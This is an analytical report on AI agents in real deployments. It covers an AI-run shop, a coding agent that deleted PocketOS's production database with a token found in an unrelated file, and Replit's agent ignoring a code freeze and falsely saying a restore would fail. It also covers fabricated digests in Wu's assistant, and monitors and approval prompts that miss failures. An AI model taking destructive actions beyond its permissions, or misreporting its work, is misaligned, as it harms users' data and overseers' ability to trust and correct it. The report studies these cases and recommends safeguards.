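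The San Francisco shop had made sales but no profit by August. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a local reporter's description of the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. KQED's photograph from early December shows an unexplained figure of $26,247.21 on the shop's screen. If that was what remained of Luna's $100,000 budget, Luna had spent almost three-quarters of it in eight months. The figure could also have been total sales, which would suggest the shop was doing somewhat better.

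Andon Labs' founders had said they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. Many new shops and cafés run by people also lose money, and publicity probably brought in early visitors who had no reason to return. The losses are therefore weak evidence that an AI can't run a shop. The missing buns and the customers who couldn't pay are better evidence, because in both cases the agents lost sales the businesses could have made.

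### Outsiders who never agreed to take part

Unlike the employees, who had at least accepted a job, the police official and the suppliers had not agreed to take part. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, called it unethical to run experiments that affect real-world systems and "steal time from people". He wants a person to approve any outgoing action that affects someone outside the experiment.

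Andon Labs argues that people need to learn about these failures before AI managers become common. Co-founder Axel Backlund told Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) that the company wants to understand how models behave in situations it expects to "happen a lot in the future". In remarks that Moneywise reproduces, co-founder Lukas Petersson said the company wanted to build more ethical systems and be open about the models' shortcomings. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, however, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing the company.

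The experiments have produced some findings that shorter tests would have missed, such as that an agent stopped using its handbook after several weeks. The company also published embarrassing details that an ordinary business would have kept private, which is evidence that the experiments are not only marketing.

But Andon Labs could have learned most of what it did from the mistakes involving outsiders without sending the messages. If a person had reviewed Mona's permit application before it went to the police, the company could still have found the invented sketch and published it. The same goes for the emails in employees' names. With human approval, the company would have missed some things, such as how suppliers react to a stream of urgent emails and whether the agent learns from their replies. That information has some value, but the company could get much of it from suppliers who had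 agreed to take part, perhaps for a fee.

If an agent sends 40 messages a day and a person needs one minute to check each, approval takes 40 minutes a day, which a research company can spare. A café owner might not want to spend that long, and could instead check only applications to officials, first messages to new suppliers, and cancellations. Willison's rule seems reasonable for an experiment, where the operator expects the agent to make mistakes and outsiders get none of the benefit.

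### The people behind the manager

Andon Labs legally employs all the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now". It also reports that the café passed a labour inspection. If Luna ran out of money, Andon Labs could still pay the workers, and they know the company is legally responsible for how Luna treats them.

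The company also kept control of the dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, which meant a person had to deliver it. Petersson said the company would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and that it was neither, because the policy had been clearly stated.

Andon Labs' staff influenced Luna's review. They told Luna to find the handbook, asked whether the worker was "really the right fit" and supplied the information about earlier warnings. When Luna proposed a formal warning, they prompted it further. The company then reviewed the recommendation its own questions had helped produce. Andon Labs acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act, but described the event as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. It is hard to know whether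 Luna would have made the same recommendation if a neutral person had asked it to review the whole record.

A stronger procedure would have someone who took no part in the conversation check the attendance records and ask the worker for an explanation before deciding. This review matters more as AI managers become less forgiving. Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed this worker much sooner, but he also warns that developers are increasingly training models to pursue their goals ruthlessly. Reviewers used to correcting an agent's leniency would then have to notice when it is too harsh.

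## The PocketOS database deletion and similar losses

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a start-up whose software car rental firms use to run their businesses. The database held bookings for PocketOS's customers, and the backups disappeared with it. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had a chance to review it first, whereas Andon Labs' staff could review Luna's decision to dismiss a worker before it took effect. PocketOS got its data back only because its hosting company, Railway, had further copies elsewhere.

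### A routine job in the test system

Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, posted an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its job and used it to send Railway a command to delete the volume, which held the production database.

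Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms the token and the command. Later reports are less reliable. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor, another company's product that used Anthropic's model. Mallett also reports a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long Railway had gone without telling him whether it could recover the data.

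When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for. Crane calls this a confession. It is good evidence that the agent had the rules, but weaker evidence of why it deleted the volume, because a model can invent a reason afterwards, as Claudius did with April Fools' Day.

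### What PocketOS lost and got back

The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe kept billing PocketOS's newest customers, whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

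*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full. Abdelwahab also says the customer has all its data back. PocketOS therefore lost the weekend's work but not the three months of bookings. It presumably had more work to do after the recovery, since it had to combine the recovered database with whatever customers had entered in the meantime.

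Another Railway customer seems to have been less lucky. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong production volume with the same command in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum. The customer asked whether Railway had its own copy. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread records no recovery. The employee may not have known about the company's disaster backups, or Railway may make the effort to restore from them only in exceptional cases. A PocketOS customer reading that thread on the Friday evening would have had little reason to expect to get the data back.

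### The barriers that were missing

When the agent met an ordinary obstacle, it should have asked Crane what to do. Its instructions suggested this, but Crane concludes that such instructions can only advise a model. Completely separating the test and production systems, with different accounts and credentials, would have been a stronger barrier. The same wrong guess would then have deleted only test data. PocketOS had a staging environment, but an agent working there could still reach production.

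It could do so because of the token in the file. A coding agent on a programmer's computer may be able to read whatever is stored there, including passwords the programmer saved months ago for another purpose. Applying least privilege therefore means limiting what the agent can find on the computer, as well as the permissions someone gives it on purpose, such as access to the orders but not the payroll. PocketOS could have kept production tokens off the machine its agent was using. Railway also offers a connection for AI tools in which the user signs in through a browser, chooses which projects the tool may use and receives a token that soon expires, so no long-lived token has to be stored in a file.

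Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. He says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab disagrees, listing tokens limited to one workspace or project, but accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens made the broadest type the easiest to get.

Even a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. PocketOS's public web addresses presumably belonged to the production system, so a token for managing them would have needed access to production. If that token could also delete volumes, the agent could have done the same damage with it. Restricting tokens by operation, as Crane demands, would close this gap, because a token that could only change web addresses could not delete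 volumes.

At the time, a delete command sent by a program took effect immediately, with no confirmation step, while anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel. Railway staff told sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that deletions sent by programs now have the same 48-hour delay.

Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Typing the volume's name, one of his suggestions, wouldn't meet that requirement because an agent can type it, but a code sent to his phone would. A delay is better than any approval prompt in one respect, because nobody has to judge the command correctly in the moment, only notice the loss in time. A 48-hour delay would have been ample for Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, but it would be too short for an archive that nobody opens until the end of the year.

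Railway's delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume, so it doesn't help when an agent logs in to a database and deletes the tables inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data this way asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS got. Someone replied that the two cases were very different because Railway's safeguard protects against deleting the volume. For deleted tables, Railway sells a separate feature that continuously records changes and can restore the database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, but the customer has to switch it on beforehand.

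Backups should have been the last protection, but a single command could delete both them and the data. Railway warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Before the PocketOS incident, tlonny had asked how to prevent this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, having often wiped test volumes and feared doing the same to production one day. If an independent backup failed to restore 5% of the time, 5% of mistaken deletions would cause permanent data loss, compared with 100% when wiping the volume also deletes its backups.

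Railway's disaster backups were independent in this sense, because they were stored at another site. Abdelwahab writes that the customer's own backups only looked unavailable, and that Railway now delays their deletion too. Still, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide written after the incident, repeats that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. It advises customers to export a full copy of the database on a schedule, for example at 3 a.m. every day. With a daily export, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings.

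Keeping two weeks of daily 10-gigabyte exports costs $2.10 a month at Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month. The guide's example puts them in a storage bucket within the same project, but the guide also allows for storage outside Railway. Outside storage is safer because a token with access to the whole account could presumably delete the bucket as well.

### Other losses

Other accounts of agents deleting data have some of the same gaps. Some are better established than others, and in the Swedish case the broadcaster denies that an AI was involved.

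| Case | Least privilege | Test and live data kept apart | Delay or undo | Independent backup | What supports the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Three months old, but the host had newer copies | Confirmed by founder and host |
| Replit, July 2025 | Missing | Missing | Worked | Replit had backups | Deletion confirmed by Replit's chief executive |
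| Website database, July 2026 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Partial | Alleged by one developer |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Missing | Defeated by links | Missing | No current copy | Alleged by one developer |
| Swedish TV season, October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Failed | Loss confirmed, AI's role denied |

In the Replit case, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the company's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but it worked when he tried it. Lemkin said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's answer. SaaStr, Lemkin's own organisation, says the agent made the mistake because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.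 Users therefore can't rely on an agent to know whether a loss it has just caused can be reversed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to The Stack, the company began work over the weekend to separate development and production databases automatically, and Masad noted that customers could restore a whole project with one click. Replit also planned a mode that lets the agent discuss changes without making them. Of these measures, only the separation would have protected Lemkin's data from an agent that ignored the freeze in its ordinary working mode.

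The July 2026 loss happened because an agent used a production database as a test database. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, on the Russian security site SecurityLab, that a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and let it run commands by itself. The agent used a tool that compares database designs and empties a scratch database before each comparison, but it gave the tool the live database instead. The loss affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The website was a personal project, and the developer could recover most of the data. The account comes from the developer's Reddit post.

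Two months later, another Reddit user described losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The developer had told Claude Code to work on a copy of a project and leave the original alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). Ten earlier jobs of this kind had gone well. For the eleventh, the agent had to refresh the copy, so it wrote a script to delete the old one. But the copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders and led to the live files. The script followed the links and deleted files there.

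Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the script counted 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files in the old copy. The script also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the loss. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* mentions that the original post has since disappeared, though that doesn't mean it was false.

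In these two cases and at PocketOS, the agent seems to have run a reasonable operation on the wrong target. Deleting a test volume, emptying a scratch database or clearing out an old copy would have been harmless. Claude Code seems to have made the same kind of error in December 2025, in a case quoted by Willison (2025), when it added a user's whole home folder to a list of folders to delete. Checking what a command is about to delete would help more here than better judgement about when to delete things. In the September case, a trial run that only counted the files would have found more than seven times as many as the old copy contained. The agent could also have renamed the old copy and built a new one beside it, which would have left the live files untouched.

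Watching the agent would have helped little, because the script deleted about 470 files a second. A developer who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost thousands. Both agents reported the damage promptly, but by the time they stopped, there was nothing left to protect. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to carry on and can make things worse, which fits Replit's agent better than these two.

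The Swedish case is the most doubtful. In October 2026, the broadcaster TV4 postponed a finished season of *The Challenge*, a reality competition, a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a claim from unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and the agent had deleted the whole edit. TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown. After investigating, it blamed "the human factor", not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

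The newspaper's sources are anonymous, whereas TV4's denial is on the record, as Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. Still, TV4 has a reason to protect its contractor, and the sources may have known more than its press office did. Nobody disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so editors have to cut the season again, and Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, gives 2027 for the new premiere. A test restore in the summer would have been worthwhile for the production company, whoever or whatever deleted the edit. Railway's guide recommends such drills, along with recording how long the restore takes and how old the copy is.

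### Who was to blame?

Crane blames Railway and Cursor, and has put off addressing the model's share of responsibility. Many people online blamed Crane instead (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). Shortly after the recovery, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

The case against Crane is that he left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway, although the documentation explained the risk. He replies that nothing warned him how powerful the token was, and that he had followed the industry's advice by paying for the most capable model and giving it explicit safety rules. His reply about the token is fairly convincing, since Railway concedes the point. The lack of a recent outside backup is harder to excuse, because a company whose customers can't work without its database needs a copy outside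 its host's control, whether or not it uses AI.

The strongest evidence against Railway is that it already had the remedy. Its website delayed deletions by 48 hours, and its staff had told a customer eleven days earlier that its API did not. Adding the delay to the API protects every customer, including those who never read the documentation. Railway could fairly answer that programs had relied on immediate deletion for years and that the request carried a valid token. But Abdelwahab acknowledges that many customers now arrive through AI agents and have less experience than the engineers Railway originally served, which makes immediate deletion harder to defend.

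Crane complains that Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands. He also lists earlier failures. In one from December 2025, he writes, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug after an agent ignored an order to run nothing. Cursor was well placed to stop the deletion because the command passed through its software. But the command was a web request to another company, and a filter can't detect that such a request will delete a database unless it covers that company's commands.

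Anthropic's model guessed when it should have checked, and it deleted the database without being asked to delete anything. A more careful model would make such deletions rarer for everyone who uses it, but not impossible. A customer can't tell in advance which of thousands of jobs will lead to one.

Each of the four parties could have prevented the loss, so asking what each should change makes more sense than looking for a single culprit. Railway and Crane had the easiest remedies: Railway could have used a delay that already existed, and Crane could have kept a backup for a few dollars a month. This is a judgement about prevention, and a court might divide the cost differently. Crane said he had contacted lawyers.

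### Why incident reports can't give a failure rate

These cases show how an agent can destroy data, but not how often it happens. To calculate a rate, we would need to know what share of losses become public and how many times an agent had the chance to delete something important and didn't. Nobody has published the second number. Ten serious deletions reported in the press in a year could therefore fit very different rates. If they were a tenth of the real total and agents did a million jobs with access to live data, the rate would be one in 10,000. If they were half the total and agents did a billion such jobs, it would be one in 50 million.

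The September developer posted only because the eleventh job went wrong, so one failure in eleven jobs is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate. An estimate would also have to count the developers whose eleventh job went well and who had nothing to post about.

News outlets also cover some losses more than others. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on April 13 lost a production database through the same Railway command, apparently for good, and received one reply on a support forum. PocketOS got its data back but made headlines in several countries because its case involved an AI agent and a written confession. Smaller losses can make the news for the same reason, such as those in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* and *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.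 Companies that lose data privately have good reasons not to disclose it, and failures that nobody notices can't be counted.

Some reported losses didn't happen. In May 2026, danniel-porto (2026) complained in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own AI agent had erased a database. Railway's automated support replied that the screenshots showed the changes marked as discarded, so they had never taken effect. Railway's agent only proposes deletions, which the user then has to apply. This safeguard had apparently worked, but a count of forum complaints by title would wrongly include the case as a data loss.

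Incident databases can preserve errors from early reports. In the OECD incident monitor, the AI-generated summary for *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", which matched the news before Railway recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page uses more cautious wording, describing the deletion as reported. Security vendors also publish totals, such as Cyera's count of 188 cases. These lists can help researchers find incidents to check, but they leave out uneventful runs, however long they get, and a company that sells protection has an interest in reporting a high number.

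The reports also don't show whether agents delete the wrong volume more often than people do, but hosting companies could find out. Railway presumably knows how many volumes its customers delete each month and, because of the 48-hour delay, can also see how many they restore. If customers restored a larger share of the volumes deleted by agents than of those deleted by people, that would suggest agents make more mistakes. This would be better evidence than confessions, though still rough, because some customers notice a mistake too late and others restore a volume simply because they changed their minds.

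## Silent failures in one assistant system over eight weeks

Many failures in long-running systems are silent, meaning that nobody hears about them in a form they can act on. People then go on relying on the system for days or weeks, whereas Jer Crane knew within minutes that his database was gone. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu built and operates.

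The assistant collects research papers and other material, keeps notes and sends digests to its user over WhatsApp and Discord. It has run continuously on one Mac since early March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. Wu protected it with 4,286 unit tests, which each check one piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with its declared rules. Nearly all of them kept passing during most of the 22 failures, which are dated from April 9 to June 2. Wu wrote a full post-mortem of each failure and counted at least 28 times when an error signal existed in the system but never reached a person in usable form.

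### Five ways for an error to go unnoticed

Wu groups the failures by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

Some errors came from the computer itself. The code worked on the Linux system where Wu developed it, but on the Mac a malformed character crashed a text-processing tool. The crash stopped the script that monitored the other jobs, and the script stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored it.

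Four incidents came from false assumptions in the code. In one, a program looked for the list of jobs in three places, but the file was in a fourth. The program ran for five days without the filtering that depended on this list. It recorded the problem in a log, but nobody read it.

In five incidents, the system lost or garbled the error message. An evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "502: Bad Gateway", which means only that some other server has failed. It failed because daytime jobs had used up the free quota at a backup model provider. The provider's reply included this reason, but the error passed through three programs on its way to Wu, and each dropped part of the explanation.

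Four incidents involved fabrication. One involved a nightly job that asks a model to find patterns across about 290 notes. A malformed character broke a request, and a logging mistake put the resulting error messages in the next step's input in place of findings from the notes. Given a page of "HTTP Error 400", the model wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent this to the user as an ordinary digest. Wu calls such a failure "fail-plausible" and considers it specific to systems built on language models. One of the four incidents doesn't fit that description, though, because an ordinary script produced the false content. When a model call failed, the script sent out leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that a model had written them.

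The largest group, with eight incidents, covers steps that nobody carried out and diagnostic tools that didn't work. One incident began with a single missing line.

### Forty-eight hours without a report

In late April, Wu added a job to produce a daily analysis. The code was finished, its tests passed, and the job list showed it as enabled. But the Mac would start the job only if someone also added a line to its schedule, and nobody did. Wu (2026) writes in a blog post that the job should have run at 22:30 on two evenings but did not. After 48 hours, the user noticed that no analysis had arrived.

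The system's safeguards against a mismatch between the job list and the schedule had faults. A check before deployment looked for only one of the two warnings that could reveal a mismatch. The tool for editing the schedule could report success after the Mac had rejected a change. Scanning the logs didn't help either, because a job that never starts doesn't write a log.

Adding the missing line would have fixed only this job, so Wu wrote a program that regularly compares the list with the schedule. For a week the program only reported its findings, which showed 36 jobs in both places. Wu then allowed it to add missing lines. It later created duplicate entries in the schedule three times, until Wu stopped the routine audit from changing anything.

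The kettle firm's owner could protect herself more simply by having the refund agent send a short message by six every evening and a separate program text her if none arrives. That program should not depend on the system it monitors. In another of Wu's incidents, the gateway that carries the assistant's messages was down for nine hours and three separate alarms failed. A quiet-hours setting blocked one of them, although it included a channel meant for emergencies.

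### Why thousands of tests missed them

A unit test runs code on made-up input, which can contain the same mistake as the code. The tests for finding the job list passed because Wu's test files followed the same wrong assumption about layout as the code. In another incident, 12 tests passed on a style of heading that the live system never produces.

For months, 67 governance checks passed without checking anything, because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field and ran an empty instruction instead. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which did not flag the violation. Wu now tests every new check this way.

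Unit tests caught almost none of the 22 failures, partly because a fault caught by a test would not have become a silent failure. The tests may have stopped hundreds of others. A person reading the assistant's messages as an ordinary user found roughly 70% of the failures, for instance by noticing that a digest looked shallow. Running the code on the Mac revealed others, as did programs that inspected the system's own checks and output. Wu doesn't give exact shares for these two methods.

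Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks of the time could have prevented them. None of the checks could have fully prevented one, and two would have given a partial warning. In 12 cases, no check had ever covered the relevant part of the system. The checks that Wu added afterwards would largely block 13 of the 15 if they recurred, but that is a much easier test, since Wu wrote them with those incidents in mind.

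Fixing individual bugs did not stop the same mistakes from recurring. Wu fixed a missing line of code in one script, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. Wu therefore began to turn each lesson into a written rule and then, where possible, into a scan of all the code. By the end of the study, Wu had 14 scans, and none of the faults they covered had come back, though some of the scans were only a few weeks old. Wu also spent half an hour a week reading the assistant's output without touching the code, and continued to find more problems this way than the automatic checks did.

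### Can software do the reading?

In October, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reported an attempt to automate part of this reading. Simple rules flag texts that show signs of past fabrications, such as error codes in a digest, and a language model then judges the flagged texts. By then Wu had 24 labelled incidents, and 16 of them had left no text to examine, as happens when a job never runs.

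The rules caught all six examples of known patterns and none of the four new ones. The reader raised no alarms in 12 days of live use, which could mean that nothing went wrong or that it missed something. It also produced ten silent failures during development. In one, it reported that a text had been cut short, when the reader's own software had removed the middle to save space.

Other researchers have had similar trouble with fluent but false output. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that report success when the task has failed. Such false reports accounted for 45 to 48% of failures in some simulated customer-service tests, but only 3% in a telecoms test where the customer also had to act. Given one false success and one other run, the best AI judge in these tests would pick out the false success about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.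 A much simpler program based on word frequencies would do so 83% of the time.

Missing work is easier to detect than invented work. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a completion check caught all seven runs in which the agent had quietly stopped early, but the monitors caught only one of three fabrications. The samples are tiny, but the difference makes sense because a program can check whether a refund email exists without verifying that its contents are true.

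Sometimes the agent cannot see the error either. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 public services that let programs search research data. Eleven accepted at least one plausible mistake without an error message, for example by ignoring a misnamed filter. An agent that asks how many samples meet two conditions may then receive a count based on only one.

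*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) recommends using imperfect monitors to rank runs for human review, since most alarms will be false when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of the kettle firm's 450 monthly refunds are wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the rest. The owner gets about 26 alarms a month, and only three or four are real, but checking 26 refunds is far less work than checking all 450.

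### How the damage grows

Wu reports that the failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the gateway outage lasted only nine hours. In the 13-hour case, the agent had saved a note in a file that the system treats as a control file, and every message to the user arrived empty. In the 60-day case, backups failed because macOS blocked the backup job from accessing the disk. macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools, whose empty results looked normal. The 60 days include several weeks that Wu spent investigating, so they cover diagnosis as well as detection. Wu estimates that silent failures in general took ten to a hundred times as long to notice as to repair.

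When a system runs every day, a fault does more harm each day it goes unnoticed. Suppose the courier changes its software and the kettle firm's agent starts to read missing delivery dates as today's date. Each day it refunds three customers who are outside the thirty-day limit, at £38 each. If the owner notices after two days, she has lost £228, but if she notices after 60 days, she has lost £6,840. If she reads the refunds once a week and spots the problem the first time she sees it, the fault lasts three and a half days on average and costs about £400.

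Later work can also build on the error, as when a wrong stock count led the kettle firm to sell a kettle it didn't have. This happened on a small scale in Wu's system, where the assistant stored an automatic alert in its chat history as if it were an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software design, and the model replied with instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. The problem differs from Luna's unused handbook, which was a failure of retrieval, because here the agent retrieved something that should not have been in its history. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers concentrate far more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

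### One system beside 86 others

This well-documented case shows that a system can pass thousands of tests and still produce a digest about an invented crisis, but a single system can't show how often this happens elsewhere. Wu's user reads the output unusually closely, so a busier person might find fewer of the failures and take longer to find them. The study also leaves out any failure that was still unnoticed in June, and some of those may have lasted longer than 60 days. Wu and Anthropic's Claude built the safeguards, investigated the incidents and wrote the paper together. Nobody independent has checked how they classified the causes, though other researchers could, because the post-mortems are public.

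*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers more systems in less depth. The researchers surveyed 306 people who build agents, concentrating on 86 systems in real or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. They recruited many participants through their professional networks, every survey question was optional, and the data date from April to November 2025, so the percentages are a rough guide to an earlier generation of agents.

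Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Wu's scheduled jobs, by contrast, run from start to finish and send out the result without approval.

People also do most of the evaluation. Among 31 respondents, 74% relied on human checks and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside people. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal set of test tasks and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparing versions in live use. That fits Wu's experience that readers notice what tests miss, but feedback can be slow. One team that automates insurance approvals learns of some mistakes only when they cost money or delay a patient's approval.

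Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main problem for developers. Their survey is weak evidence for this, because only 11 of 29 respondents ranked "core technical performance" first, and that category also includes speed and computing costs. The interviews support the conclusion better. Teams said they limited what their agents could do because they couldn't otherwise make them reliable enough, and six gave their agents read-only access to data. One of those agents diagnoses faults in live software and writes reports for engineers, who decide what to change. It can't break the software by itself, but if it stopped writing reports, the engineers might think there were no faults.

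## How people supervise Claude Code, and OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

Pan and colleagues had to ask developers how soon a person steps in. Anthropic can measure how long users leave Claude Code alone and when they stop it, and it published these measurements in February 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that it had withdrawn a long-running model from its own staff after failures that its tests had missed, and had later restored their access.

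### Forty-five seconds at a time

Anthropic used two sets of data. Its Claude Code records cover whole sessions, so they show when the agent started, when it stopped and who stopped it. The other set is the sample of customers' tool calls. The finding that only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible comes from this sample, so it doesn't describe Claude Code. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude classify them. Claude classified 73% of the customers' calls as having a person involved, but that is an upper limit, because checks showed that it sometimes reported a person when no one was involved.

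A turn starts with the user's message and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. That threshold had been under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, and METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, meaning that the model succeeds at about half of tasks that long. Anthropic warns against comparing turn lengths directly with METR's estimate. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, the same model's horizon at 99% success would be about four minutes, so people who keep their turns short may have judged the agent correctly.

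The agent also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in about 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to get approval for an action in 11%. Developers seem to want such questions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical code and 57% when instructions were ambiguous. Constant questions are less welcome. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a design for supervising coding agents, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones.

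Asking a question can prevent a mistake only if the model detects its own uncertainty. The PocketOS agent guessed and went ahead. Because models' confidence is a poor guide to when they will fail, they will make many mistakes without asking first.

### Why approving every action stops working

Users approved 93% of the actions Claude Code asked them to approve, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in the spring. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%.

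A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If the kettle firm's agent gets 99% of refunds right, a careful owner will approve 99% of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. Some of the difference between plans and commands is natural, because people can reasonably disagree about the choices in a plan, whereas most commands are routine.

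Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The kettle firm's owner, approving 150 calls in one sitting, would reach that point a third of the way through.

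The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own files. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The exact percentage probably wouldn't hold elsewhere. The decline is harder to dismiss, unless the testers who saw the dangerous command late were less careful to begin with.

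Even an attentive person often can't tell what approving a request will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. The requests show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the program contains to run.

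A request also shows only one step. Suppose a customer of the kettle firm reports a cracked lid. On Monday the agent asks to send her a replacement kettle, which seems fair. On Thursday she writes again, annoyed by the wait, and the agent asks to give her £38 of store credit. The next week it asks to refund the original order because the record shows a damaged item. An owner who sees each request alone might approve all three and so compensate the customer three times for one cracked lid.

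In any case, agents write too much for people to read carefully. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Many now build tools that show them what the agents are doing.

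### Better-aimed supervision or complacency?

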